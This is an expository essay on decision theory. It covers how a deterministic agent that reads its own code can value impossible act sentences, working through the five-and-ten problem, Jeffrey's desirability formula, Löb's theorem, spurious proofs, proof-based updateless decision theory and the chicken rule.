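# Valuing logically impossible sentences when an agent reasons about its own choice

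## What it means to value a sentence

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and wants. In most versions of the theory, each option has a value, and the agent should pick an option with the highest value. The five-and-ten problem is a simple choice in which this advice is surprisingly hard to follow. A computer program that can read its own code can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It cares only about money, so it should obviously take the ten. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to good reasoning by agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write the problem as two short programs. The agent, A, has an output A() that is either 5 or 10. The universe, U, returns 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. The two can refer to each other's code by quining, a trick that lets a program's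 text contain a description of itself.

To prefer the ten, the agent presumably has to compare "I take the ten" with "I take the five", and the second is an odd thing to evaluate. A is a deterministic agent, so its program and its input fix its output. If the output is 10, then A() = 5 is false in the way that 7 × 8 = 55 is false. No difference in the weather or in the bills would have made it true, and an agent that can read its own code could in principle work this out. A person who leaves a five-dollar bill on the table can say that she might have taken it, but there seems to be no possible situation in which the program outputs 5. Yet the agent needs to know how good that situation would be in order to compare its two options.

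Demski and Garrabrant ask how to formalize the thought that taking one bill leads to better consequences than taking the other, when an agent that knew itself well enough would see that one of the two scenarios is inconsistent. This problem affects what agents do, at least for idealized programs. Some agents of this kind find a valid proof that taking the ten would earn them nothing, so they take the five. But we first need to ask the more basic question of what sort of thing an agent values when it values an option.

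### Sentences and propositions

A sentence is a string of words or symbols, and the proposition it expresses is its meaning. "It is raining" and "Il pleut" are different sentences that express the same proposition. An act sentence, such as "I take the five" or A() = 5, describes what an agent does.

Philosophers and decision theorists commonly model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is an abstract representation of how things are or could be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the proposition that it rains at a certain time is the set of all worlds where it rains at that time, and it is true if the actual world is in that set. The model is popular because it lets us treat logic and probability in terms of sets. "And" becomes the overlap of two sets, "or" becomes their union, and "not" becomes everything outside the set.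 One proposition entails another when the first set lies inside the second. A probability function assigns numbers to these sets.

The standard model cannot distinguish one necessary truth from another, or one necessary falsehood from another. The weather varies between possible worlds, but logic and arithmetic do not, so every truth of arithmetic corresponds to the set of all worlds and every arithmetical falsehood to the empty set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the examples "Kennedy was both shot and not" and "2 + 3 = 6", which are about different things but express the same proposition in this model, the empty set.

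If the program takes the ten, A() = 5 is a third sentence for that list. So is "A() = 5 and U() = 5", which says that the agent takes the five and gets five dollars, and so is "A() = 5 and U() = 1,000,000", which says that it takes the five and gets a million. A reader of U's code has no difficulty telling these two apart, and would call the first a sensible account of what the five is worth and the second nonsense. The standard model has one object for both. (Some logicians add impossible worlds to the stock so as to separate such sentences, a repair with costs of its own.)

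### Acts as propositions

These problems don't arise in a theory that attaches value to something other than propositions, as Leonard Savage's older theory did. Savage, a statistician, treated an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, or a table that lists what the act would bring about in each state. We can evaluate the table whether or not anyone performs the act. Jeffrey (1974), in *Frameworks for preference*, describes the alternative that he and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed about a decade after Savage. In their theory, an agent prefers some propositions to others, and the agent is part of nature, so its acts are part of the states of nature rather than applied to them from outside. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, describes Jeffrey's acts as the propositions that the agent can make true at will.

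According to the encyclopedia's entry on decision theory, Jeffrey's theory has an agent assess its own options as if from a third-person perspective, which is arguably a weakness if the theory is meant to capture the agent's own point of view. This perspective is less of a distortion for a program that reads its own code, because the program's output is one more fact about the world it is reasoning about. Jeffrey complained that Savage treats man and nature "dualistically", and forty-five years later Demski and Garrabrant use the word "dualistic" for models in which the agent stands outside its environment and acts on it through fixed channels. Jeffrey's theory is therefore the natural place to look for a way to value A() = 5, and it also has a definite formula.

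### Jeffrey's desirability formula

In Jeffrey's theory the value of a proposition, its desirability, is a weighted average of the values of the ways in which it could be true. If X is a proposition and w ranges over the worlds in X, then

V(X) = Σ P(w | X) · V(w)

where P(w | X) is the probability of w given X, i.e. P(w) divided by P(X), and V(w) is how good the agent takes w to be. The encyclopedia states the formula for any division of X into mutually exclusive parts that together exhaust it. Single worlds are simply the finest such division.

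For example, a woman has not yet decided which bill to take and suspects that the ten may be a forgery. Three worlds are enough to model her problem.

| World | Probability | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the five | 0.40 | 5 |
| She takes the ten and it is genuine | 0.45 | 10 |
| She takes the ten and it is forged | 0.15 | 0 |

"I take the ten" is true in the last two worlds, so its probability is 0.60. Given that she takes it, the chance that the bill is genuine is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and the chance that it is forged is 0.25. The desirability of taking the ten is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.50. "I take the five" is true in only one world and has desirability 5, so she should take the ten. If her probability of taking the ten were 0.06 instead of 0.60, with the same three-to-one odds that the bill is genuine, the desirability would still be 7.50. An act's desirability does not depend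 on how likely she thinks it is, provided that the probability is not zero.

The formula also gives the same value to any two sentences that are true in the same worlds, however they are worded. "I do not leave the ten where it is" is true in the same two worlds as "I take the ten", so its value is also 7.50. V applies to sets of worlds, and a sentence has the value of the set of worlds in which it is true.

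Now put the empty proposition in for X. It contains no worlds, so there is nothing to average, and its probability is zero, so each weight would require a division by zero. One might say that a sum with no terms is 0 and leave it at that. But the weights in an average have to add up to 1, and here there are none. Multiplying the formula through by P(X) makes the situation clearer:

P(X) · V(X) = Σ P(w) · V(w)

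For the empty proposition, both sides of the equation are 0 whatever the value of V(X), so 5, 10 and minus a million all satisfy it. The formula therefore does not determine a value for the empty proposition.

The formal theory also leaves the desirability of the impossible proposition undefined. Bolker proved the theorem that connects Jeffrey's formula to preferences. If a preference ranking over propositions meets certain conditions, then there are a probability function and a desirability function such that the ranking always favours the more desirable proposition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem, the probability function covers every proposition in the collection, but the ranking and the desirability function exclude the impossible one. An agent can thus believe that the impossible proposition has probability zero, but has no preference about it. According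 to the encyclopedia, only propositions with a probability greater than zero enter the ranking.

Averaging, the theory's distinctive condition, is the reason for excluding the empty proposition. The encyclopedia explains that if p and q cannot both be true and one is more desirable than the other, then "p or q" should fall strictly between them. In the example, the proposition that she takes one bill or the other has desirability 6.50, which lies between 5 and 7.50. Let q be the empty proposition, which is incompatible with everything. Then "p or q" is just p, which cannot lie strictly between itself and something else, so the empty proposition could be neither better nor worse than p. Since p was arbitrary, the empty proposition would have to tie with every proposition, and an agent that ranked it would be indifferent between five dollars and ten.

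In *Desire Beyond Belief*, an article on whether desires could be a kind of belief about what is good, Hájek and Pettit (2004) count the empty set among the propositions and say that the value function assigns a real number to each proposition. Taken literally, that includes the empty set, for which their formula supplies no number. This may be a slip, though it does not harm their argument. Setting the missing value to 0 would make the claim true, but the choice would be arbitrary because, as they note, an agent's preferences fix its value function only up to a family of rescalings, some of which move the zero. The more serious objection is that whatever number we chose would be the value of "I take the five", "I take the five and get a million dollars" and "2 + 3 = 6" alike, so the agent could learn nothing from it about five-dollar bills.

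### Intensional and hyperintensional valuation

A valuation that works through sets of worlds cannot separate these sentences. Logicians' terms help describe one that could. A context is extensional if one can swap any two sentences with the same truth value inside it without changing the result, as in "It is not the case that ...". Valuing is not extensional, since "I win the lottery" and "I break my leg" may both be false and nobody values them alike. A context is intensional if one can swap sentences that are true in the same possible worlds, and hyperintensional if even that swap can change the result.

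A valuation is intensional if it gives logically equivalent sentences the same value, and hyperintensional if it can give them different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hyperintensionality gives the example of someone who is thinking of applying for a job and hears either "You have 40% chances of succeeding" or "You have 60% chances of failing". Neither sentence can be true without the other, so an intensional valuation must value them alike, while a hyperintensional valuation may treat the first as better news. People do seem to value the two differently. The entry cites psychological studies in which people who hear the first sentence are readier to believe in a good outcome, and are thus more likely to apply.

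"Hyperintensional" was originally defined in terms of logical equivalence, but many philosophers now define it in terms of necessary equivalence. For the program, equivalence has to include arithmetic as well as logic, because A() = 5 is false as a matter of computation. A hyperintensional valuation also has to apply to sentences, or at least to something finer than sets of worlds, because two equivalent sentences pick out the same set and a function cannot give one set two values.

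Most decision theorists would regard the applicant's response as a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, hold that rational choice requires preferences between options not to reverse when the same problem is described differently. Their subjects' preferences did reverse, in real and hypothetical choices about money and in questions about the loss of human lives. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call the requirement "invariance" and observe that people obey it when they can see plainly that it applies, but often violate it otherwise. This supports the requirement, because the violations look more like slips than considered preferences. Bradley similarly writes that the solution to a decision problem should not depend on how one chooses to represent it, although he means the choice of which features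 to put in a decision table as well as the choice of words.

If two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances, whoever gets one also gets the other, so nothing in the world could justify valuing them differently. An agent that does value them differently might also pay to swap one for the other, and a trader could exploit this to guarantee that the agent loses money.

Ignorance is a standard excuse for breaking the rule. Mahtani (2017), in *Philosophy of Language for Decision Theory Part 1*, points out that a person can be very confident that John likes Mary and quite unsure of some convoluted but logically equivalent claim. She thinks that people, arguably even rational people, can also prefer one of two equivalent sentences to the other. Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of belief and choice in terms of probability and value, does not allow this because, as Bradley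 says, it assumes that decision makers are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe all logical truths and accept every logical consequence of their attitudes. He thinks this assumption is unrealistic for agents with limited time and computing power. A program that has not finished working out its own output is such an agent, so at least for a while it can be excused for not knowing which act sentence is false.

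In the two-bill case, it is less clear that ignorance fully explains the difference in value. The sentences about the 40% and the 60% are equivalent because the same circumstances make both true. For a program that takes the ten, "I take the five and get five dollars" and "I take the five and get a million dollars" are equivalent because no circumstances make either true. The argument that nothing could justify a difference in value was persuasive when both sentences described the same outcome, but here there is no outcome. The job applicant's difference in value should disappear once the applicant sees the equivalence, but it is not obvious that this one does. A person who is certain that the program takes the ten will still say that the five would have paid five dollars and not a million, and it is hard to see how the program could have good grounds for its choice without some judgement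 of that kind. If the judgement is a valuation of A() = 5, it distinguishes between sentences that the standard theory treats as the same, which breaks a rule that most decision theorists consider a requirement of reason. The dispute is over whether an agent that breaks the rule here is at fault, or whether a deterministic agent has to break it to choose at all.

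## Why a deterministic agent seems to need distinctions among impossible sentences

The argument that a deterministic agent has to value equivalent sentences differently has five steps.

1. An agent that chooses by comparing its options must rank its act sentences by value.
2. A deterministic agent has only one output, so all but one of its act sentences are logically false.
3. Logically false sentences are all equivalent to one another, so an intensional valuation gives them one shared value or no value.
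4. A valuation that treats all the untaken options alike does not rank them.
5. So the agent's valuation must be hyperintensional.

The problem is easier to see with three bills than with two. In the three-bill case, the program A can take a five, a ten or a twenty, and it takes the twenty. The universe U again returns whatever number A returns. A() = 5 and A() = 10 are then true in no world, so an intensional valuation has to give them the same value, although anyone who reads U can see that the ten is worth twice as much as the five.

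There is no such tie when only the five and the ten are on the table. If A takes the ten, one act sentence is true and the other is false, so they are not equivalent and an intensional valuation may rank them. We could set the value of the empty proposition at 5, and the ranking would be right, though only by luck. The standard two-bill problem therefore makes the difficulty look smaller than it is. Jeffrey's formula gives no value for the one rejected act, but we could choose a value that works, whereas with three bills no single value is right for both rejected acts.

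Even if A only needs the twenty to come top, and the order of the other two doesn't matter, giving every false act sentence the same value c works only if someone has already compared the bills. Suppose the true act sentence gets its actual payoff. If c is 0, whichever bill the agent takes comes top. If it takes the five, for example, A() = 5 is true and has a value of 5, while the other two sentences are worth 0, so the agent has no reason to regret its choice. If c is 25, the false sentences are always valued above the true one, so every choice looks wrong. If c is 15, only the twenty beats its rivals, but whoever picked 15 already knew that the best bill was worth more than that and the next best was worth less.

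Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, defends the first two steps together. Let f be the agent's decision function, x its situation and b the best act. If f is optimal, then f(x) = b, and f(x) = c is impossible for any other act c. Yet to find out that b is best, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c. Topper's inference that any optimal decision function must somehow deal with such questions is too strong, because a program consisting of the single line "return 20" is optimal in the three-bill case and deals with none. The first step is therefore limited to agents that choose by comparing. The second step still applies to agents that randomize. An agent may decide to toss a coin, but as Topper says, it reached that decision deterministically, so every sentence saying that it does something other than toss the coin is false.

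### Three senses of "logically false"

A() = 5 is false for a program that takes the twenty, but pure logic alone can't show this, as it can for "it is raining and it is not raining". Logic settles the meaning of "and", "not" and "every" but leaves the symbol A open, and on some readings of A the sentence is true. To show that it is false, we also need the text of the program and enough arithmetic to describe what happens when it runs. Logicians can code each step of a computation as a number, which turns A() = 5 into a complicated, false claim about whole numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the comparison with arithmetic in *Functional Decision Theory*, where they say that there is no possible world where a decision function has a different output on the same input, any more than there are worlds where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

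"Logically false" can mean at least three things. The sentence may be false, whether or not anyone could show it. It may be refutable in some theory T, usually Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), meaning that T proves its negation. Or the agent may already have refuted it by finding such a proof. If T proves only truths, every sentence the agent has refuted in T is refutable in T, and every sentence refutable in T is false. But a false sentence may not be refutable in T, and the agent may not have refuted every sentence that is.

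For an ordinary program that halts, false act sentences are also refutable. The program's run is a finite calculation that Peano arithmetic can check, so the theory proves A() = 20 and, since 20 is not 5, refutes A() = 5. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev explains that when an agent in a deterministic universe does one thing, the sentence "if the agent does something else, Santa appears" is true in the logician's sense of "if", and in a computable universe any reasonable formal system can prove it. Slepnev separates falsity from refutability by giving the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program ever stops. The agent still has exactly one output, but T may now be unable to prove which one it is.

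A refutable sentence may also go unrefuted for a long time. If A takes a year to run, nobody who relies on running it will know its output on the first day. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) notes that someone who understands logic and has read a program's code may still not know its output. An agent that is still deciding is normally in this position, because its deliberation is part of the run. Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* likewise observes that the environment already takes the agent's actual decision into account, but that the agent does not normally know the decision beforehand.

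The five-step argument is sound for plain falsity, at least if "equivalent" means true in the same worlds and arithmetic is the same in all of them. But a valuation could respect a narrower equivalence. It would give two sentences the same value whenever T proves them equivalent, and otherwise may give them different values. The number of options that T refutes is what matters for such a valuation.

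### When a theory makes two options equivalent

Let a and b be two act sentences that exclude each other, and suppose that T proves this, i.e. T proves "not both a and b". Benson-Tilsen (2014) makes the same assumption about agents that reason formally, on the ground that a clear enough encoding of the environment makes such basic facts easy to prove. Then:

T proves a ↔ b if and only if T proves ¬a and T proves ¬b.

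If T refutes both sentences, it proves that they have the same truth value, so it proves a ↔ b. Conversely, suppose that T proves a ↔ b. Then T proves that if a holds, b holds too. Since T rules out both holding, it proves ¬a. The same argument with a and b exchanged proves ¬b.

So if T refutes at most one option, no two options are equivalent in T, and a valuation that gives equivalent sentences the same value can rank the options in any order. If T refutes two or more options, such a valuation must give those options the same value. In the three-bill case, Peano arithmetic refutes both A() = 5 and A() = 10, so they tie. With two bills, a consistent theory that proves that A takes one or the other cannot refute both options, so a tie is never forced.

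Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which the tie leads to a wrong answer. A program always outputs Low, which earns 1, though Med would earn 2 and High would earn 3. They use a proof-search procedure to find the program's best action. Peano arithmetic refutes both A() = High and A() = Med, so it proves that either action, if taken, would earn 3. If the procedure considers Med first, it returns Med as the best action. Peano arithmetic can't favour High, because the same conclusions follow from both sentences.

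To rank its options correctly, the agent needs T to show what each act leads to. T does this by proving sentences of the form a → U() = u, where u is a payoff and the arrow is the ordinary "if" of logic, which counts as true whenever the first part is false. If T refutes a, it therefore proves a → U() = u for every number u. Conversely, if T proves two different payoffs for a, such as 5 and 1,000,000, it refutes a, because U has only one output. So if T proves at least one payoff for an act, it proves exactly one if and only if it does not refute the act. This is why an agent can choose wrongly between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, even though their values never tie. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that reasons that it will never choose the five, infers that choosing the five implies an arbitrarily high payoff, and therefore chooses it.

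An agent that gets its values from T therefore needs a theory from which it can work out the results of each act, but not which act it will take. Any method of valuing untaken acts must meet some version of this requirement. Even if the method uses probabilities or another kind of conditional, it must let the agent work out what an untaken act would lead to and distinguish that act from the other untaken acts.

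A theory T can distinguish the agent's options if it leaves out enough information about the agent A. Suppose T contains the code of U, basic arithmetic, and only one fact about A, that it returns 5, 10 or 20. T then proves that A() = 5 leads to a payoff of 5, and likewise for 10 and 20, and it refutes none of the three options. In Slepnev's own example, too, we can derive the payoffs from the universe's code without using the agent's. Adding A's program text to T introduces only true statements, but T then refutes two of the options and can no longer distinguish their payoffs.

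Staying ignorant would be simple if the agent appeared in the universe only once and under its own name. But another machine may be running a copy of A, perhaps in a different programming language, and the payoff may depend on what the copy does. To work out what follows from A() = 5, T must then prove that the copy also returns 5. That proof generally requires A's source code and much general reasoning about programs, and a theory that has both can usually also check a run of A. Slepnev says that the agent has to find its copies, since nobody tells it where they are. In the comments on the post, Nesov suggests replacing A with an equivalent program that T cannot understand, but then concedes that anyone who could find every instance of A to replace would already have solved the problem.

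### Soares and Fallenstein's case for counterpossibles

Copies are also central to Soares and Fallenstein's case for studying counterpossibles, conditionals of the form "if X were so, Y would be so" where X is impossible. They want a precise account of what it is to find the best available action, and begin with a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, which raises the question of what "would happen" if it selected another. They admit that the question looks ill-defined, but say that any decision procedure embedded in an environment faces it.

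None of this requires counterpossibles yet, because causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would cause, can handle it without supposing anything logically impossible. In the version considered here, we draw a graph of causes and effects, cut the links from the action's causes to the action, set the action to the one being evaluated, and trace its effects. For example, we might suppose that the machine's arm moves towards the five even though its program directed it to the twenty. A hardware fault could cause this.

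Soares and Fallenstein object to the causal answer with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents that know they are identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. An agent that defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Neither agent's act causes the other's, so a causal reasoner holds fixed some probability p that the other cooperates. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. But the agents cannot act differently, because the same algorithm gives the same output on the same input. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should imagine its algorithm giving a different output, rather than its hardware moving differently. Both agents get 2 if the algorithm outputs "cooperate" and 1 if it outputs "defect", so the agent should cooperate. One of these suppositions is logically impossible,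 so they think decision theory needs counterpossibles.

The motivation has two parts, and the second matters more. A deterministic agent needs some account of what would happen if it acted otherwise. The twin case shows that a hardware fault is inadequate as that account, since a fault in one machine would not change the other's behaviour. A reader who thinks that defection is rational here, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge many decision theorists do, has much less reason to suppose anything impossible.

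They also don't claim to know how to do it. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate if it output something else, and what that would do to other algorithms. They are not sure that these questions are meaningful, or that a satisfactory general method exists. Their best evidence that there is something to find is an example from computer science. Most of the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve). This conditional seems likely to remain sensible even after somebody proves that P ≠ NP. In pure logic, however, it would then be no better than any other conditional that begins "if P = NP".

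### Which step to deny

Some replies reject the first step, that the agent must rank all its act sentences. The agent could instead leave out any act it is certain it will not perform. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this policy to evidential decision theory, which values an act by the results to expect given that one does it. They take the theory to ignore acts with probability zero. But under this policy, an agent certain of taking the five has no other act to compare with it.

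Other replies deny that the untaken options are impossible. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Such agents are possible, so the supposition is contingent, and different suppositions of this sort are true in different worlds. A causal decision theorist who takes the option to be the movement of the arm gives a similar reply.

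The test of tracing results applies here too. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used some other decision function, and they object with Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty, based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The predictor studied the agent's actual function. For the forecast to change with the choice, the agent must suppose that the predictor treated this function as if it gave an output it does not give, which is again an impossible supposition. This objection counts against descriptions that change the agent but not the forecast. It is less clear that the objection counts against Schwarz's description, because a predictor may well have noticed what kind of agent it was dealing with. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's certainty that it follows their theory without explaining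 why.

One reply to the third step is that equivalence should depend on what the agent has worked out. An agent that has refuted none of its options can treat them all as possible, and can rank them without giving different values to sentences it knows to be equivalent. This is a natural description of deliberation. Topper says that before the agent chooses, the act it will not choose may seem "conceptually" possible to it, though that act is logically impossible. But the reply no longer works once the agent learns its choice, and some agents learn it early. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a logically omniscient agent that knows its own code must know its own action, and that a more realistic agent may have the same problem.

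Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes the decision theorist James Joyce, who thinks it absurd for an agent's view of how advisable an act is to depend on how likely she thinks she is to perform it. Jeffrey's desirability avoids this dependence while the probability is above zero, but it is undefined at zero. If Joyce is right, it is odd that a small final drop in probability should remove the value altogether. An agent that ranked taking the five below taking the ten while it was undecided seems to have no reason to abandon that ranking when it proves that it will take neither.

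One can also accept the first four steps and resist the fifth. Joyce holds that decision theories disagree about the perspective from which to evaluate acts, not about value itself. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt this view for their own theory. On this view, the agent's values for outcomes could be intensional. The distinction between A() = 5 and A() = 10 would come from how the agent builds a hypothetical situation from each sentence before it values anything.

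Yudkowsky and Soares accept that agents must suppose impossible things, and call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about sentences such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either that sentence or its negation is probably a contradiction. But nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, so the mathematicians' ease shows only that people can reason about a sentence that may be refutable but hasn't yet been refuted. For an agent that has finished working out its own output, the better analogy is the example of P = NP after a proof that P ≠ NP.

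## Valuing actions by searching for proofs

An agent can work out what an impossible act sentence leads to without any special logic for impossible things. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of sentences of the form A() = a → U() = u, where the arrow is the material conditional, the ordinary "if" of logic. When it finds a proof, it treats u as the value of a.

Demski and Garrabrant use their two programs to show how this can go wrong. In outline, the programs are:

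```
A():
  search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
      (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
  if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
  otherwise return 10

U():
  if A() = 10, return 10
  if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent takes the five only if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten by default. If the search for a proof goes on long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the five pays less.

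### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P", then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem says that PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P" (□P → P) only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because PA's proofs are reliable, so one might expect it to prove □P → P for every sentence. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves its own consistency. Suppose that PA proves □P → P, and add ¬P to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory then proves ¬□P, which says that PA does not prove P. But adding ¬P to PA leads to a contradiction only if PA proves P, so the enlarged theory has in effect proved its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, which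 means that PA proves P.

Now let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)", according to which taking the ten gives a utility of 0. The following proof shows that the agent takes the five. Its first five steps can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
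4. The agent did not return 10, so A() = 10 is false. A conditional with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So P is true if PA proves it. In other words, PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The search finds this proof, and the agent takes the five.

Step 2 assumes that the search is long enough. Any real search is finite, so a rigorous version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

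Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof, although it contains no error and P is true. PA also proves, directly from the universe's code, that taking the ten pays 10. This conflicts with the payoff P gives for the ten, so together they refute A() = 10. But the agent acts only on proofs in which the five does better, so the proof that the ten pays 10 has no effect on it. More thinking would not help. The agent makes P true by taking the five, and it never observes what the ten would have paid.

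People can have equally odd beliefs about the options they reject. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the ten and who, when she considers taking the five, thinks "I'd have to be blind!" Her belief is harmless because the five really is worse, but the program's absurd belief is about the ten and leads it to take the five. A little uncertainty about the situation often doesn't fix this, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still reason the same way about that case.

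Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, since the program takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. A fairer program would look for any proof about what the two acts pay and then take the act that pays more. Its choice would depend on the order of the search. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the ten here, because the correct payoffs follow from a few lines of code.

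Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out how the search order affects the agent's choice. The agent has a halting oracle, so it can find out whether PA proves any sentence. For each act, it goes through a list of possible payoffs and stores the first one that PA proves for that act. It then takes the act with the highest stored payoff. If PA does not refute an act, the agent stores the act's true payoff. If PA refutes the act, PA proves every payoff for it, and the agent stores whichever comes first on the list.

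For example, suppose the list for the five begins with 5 and the list for the ten begins with 0. If PA proves that the agent will not take the ten, the agent stores 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, so it does not take the ten. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent will not take the ten. If the list for the ten begins with 10 instead, the argument fails, because a proof that the agent will not take the ten would lead the agent to store 10 for the ten and take it. Löb's theorem can therefore cause trouble only when PA can prove which proof the agent would find first. Benson-Tilsen points out that without this restriction the same reasoning would also show that the agent takes the ten, and PA would be inconsistent.

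Benson-Tilsen proves that only one kind of search order guarantees the best payoff regardless of which payoff each act yields. In that order, every act's list must begin with the best possible payoff or with a symbol that ranks above all payoffs.

### Proof-based updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that chooses an act by searching for proofs. It is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which draws on ideas that Wei Dai and Yudkowsky came up with independently. UDT evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs it everywhere the algorithm runs. The proof-based version takes the code of the universe and of the agent, and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each act a in turn whether PA proves that A() = a implies that outcome, and it returns the first act that passes. If no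 act passes, it tries the second-best outcome, and so on down the list. If no act passes for any outcome, it returns the first act on its list of acts.

In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. PA does not prove that cooperating earns 3, and it does not prove that defecting earns 3 either, because the twin would defect too. The procedure then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, and returns "cooperate". It does not need a list of where the agent's copies are, because a proof about what follows from A() = a must account for them.

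Before moving on from an outcome, the procedure must determine that PA has no proof of the relevant sentences. No ordinary program can decide this in general, so the procedure needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein consider this forgivable because they want to define the best action, not to write software. A more serious limitation is that PA may be too weak to prove what an action leads to, especially if the environment contains other agents searching for proofs about this one.

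The procedure can fail when applied to a program other than itself, even in simple cases such as the program that always outputs Low.

| Act | What it would earn | Payoffs PA proves for it |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Med | 2 | 3, 2 and 1 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |

PA refutes both High and Med, so the procedure finds a proof that each leads to the outcome 3. It returns whichever it checks first, so it gets the right answer only if it checks High first.

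The procedure fails even when the program chooses well. Suppose the program always outputs High, which earns 3. PA proves that the payoff is 3 if the program outputs High. It also proves this for Med and Low, because it proves that the program outputs neither. If Low comes first on the list of acts, the procedure returns Low as the best act, although it is the worst. In effect, the procedure gives every refuted act the value of the best outcome.

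Assigning the best outcome to refuted acts protects the procedure when it evaluates itself. Let A be a program that runs the procedure on its own code. (Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.) Soares and Fallenstein credit Benson-Tilsen with the following argument. Suppose that PA refutes some act a. Then PA proves that a leads to the best outcome, so the search stops in the first round. It cannot stop at a, because the agent would then do a, and PA has proved that it doesn't. So the agent does another act that PA proves will lead to the best outcome, and it gets that outcome. If PA refutes no act, then none of the proofs the agent finds relies on the falsity of an act sentence, and the agent gets the best outcome that PA can prove to be attainable.

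Soares and Fallenstein say that this follows from the consistency of PA, but it needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA is sound, i.e. that it proves only truths. A consistent theory could still prove a false statement about what the agent does.

In the five-and-ten problem, the procedure takes the ten. If it happens to check the ten first, its reasoning can be reproduced in PA, which then proves A() = 10. PA therefore refutes A() = 5 and "proves" that taking the five would also pay 10. This does no harm because the agent already gets the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant's program fails because it can give a refuted act a low value. The program then has a reason not to take the act, which makes the refutation correct. If a refuted act instead has the highest possible value, the agent would take it unless another act did equally well.

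### The chicken rule

The agent that Slepnev describes in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gets similar protection from an explicit instruction. It first checks whether the formal system proves A() ≠ a for some act a, and if so, it immediately does a. Otherwise it looks for a provable payoff for each act and takes the act with the highest. If some act has no provable payoff, the procedure fails. Benson-Tilsen credits the first step, the "chicken rule", to Nesov. A comment on Slepnev's post gives an early wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

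The name comes from the idea that the agent plays chicken with the universe by threatening to do whatever PA proves it will not do. If PA proved that the agent would not take the five, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it refutes none of the agent's options, and the agent never has to carry out the threat.

Slepnev applies the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor has forecast that the agent will take only that box. PA can prove from the universe's code that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. If PA also proved that taking only the second box pays $42, the two payoffs would contradict each other, and PA could prove that the agent doesn't take only that box. The chicken rule would then make the agent do so, and PA would have proved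 something false. A sound theory therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes only the second box.

The rule also solves the three-bill problem. PA proves that the five pays 5, the ten pays 10 and the twenty pays 20, and it proves no other payoffs. The agent takes the twenty, so A() = 5 and A() = 10 are both false, but PA refutes neither. It therefore does not prove them equivalent, and their values can differ. If PA did prove two act sentences equivalent, it would prove the same payoffs for both, and the agent would value them equally.

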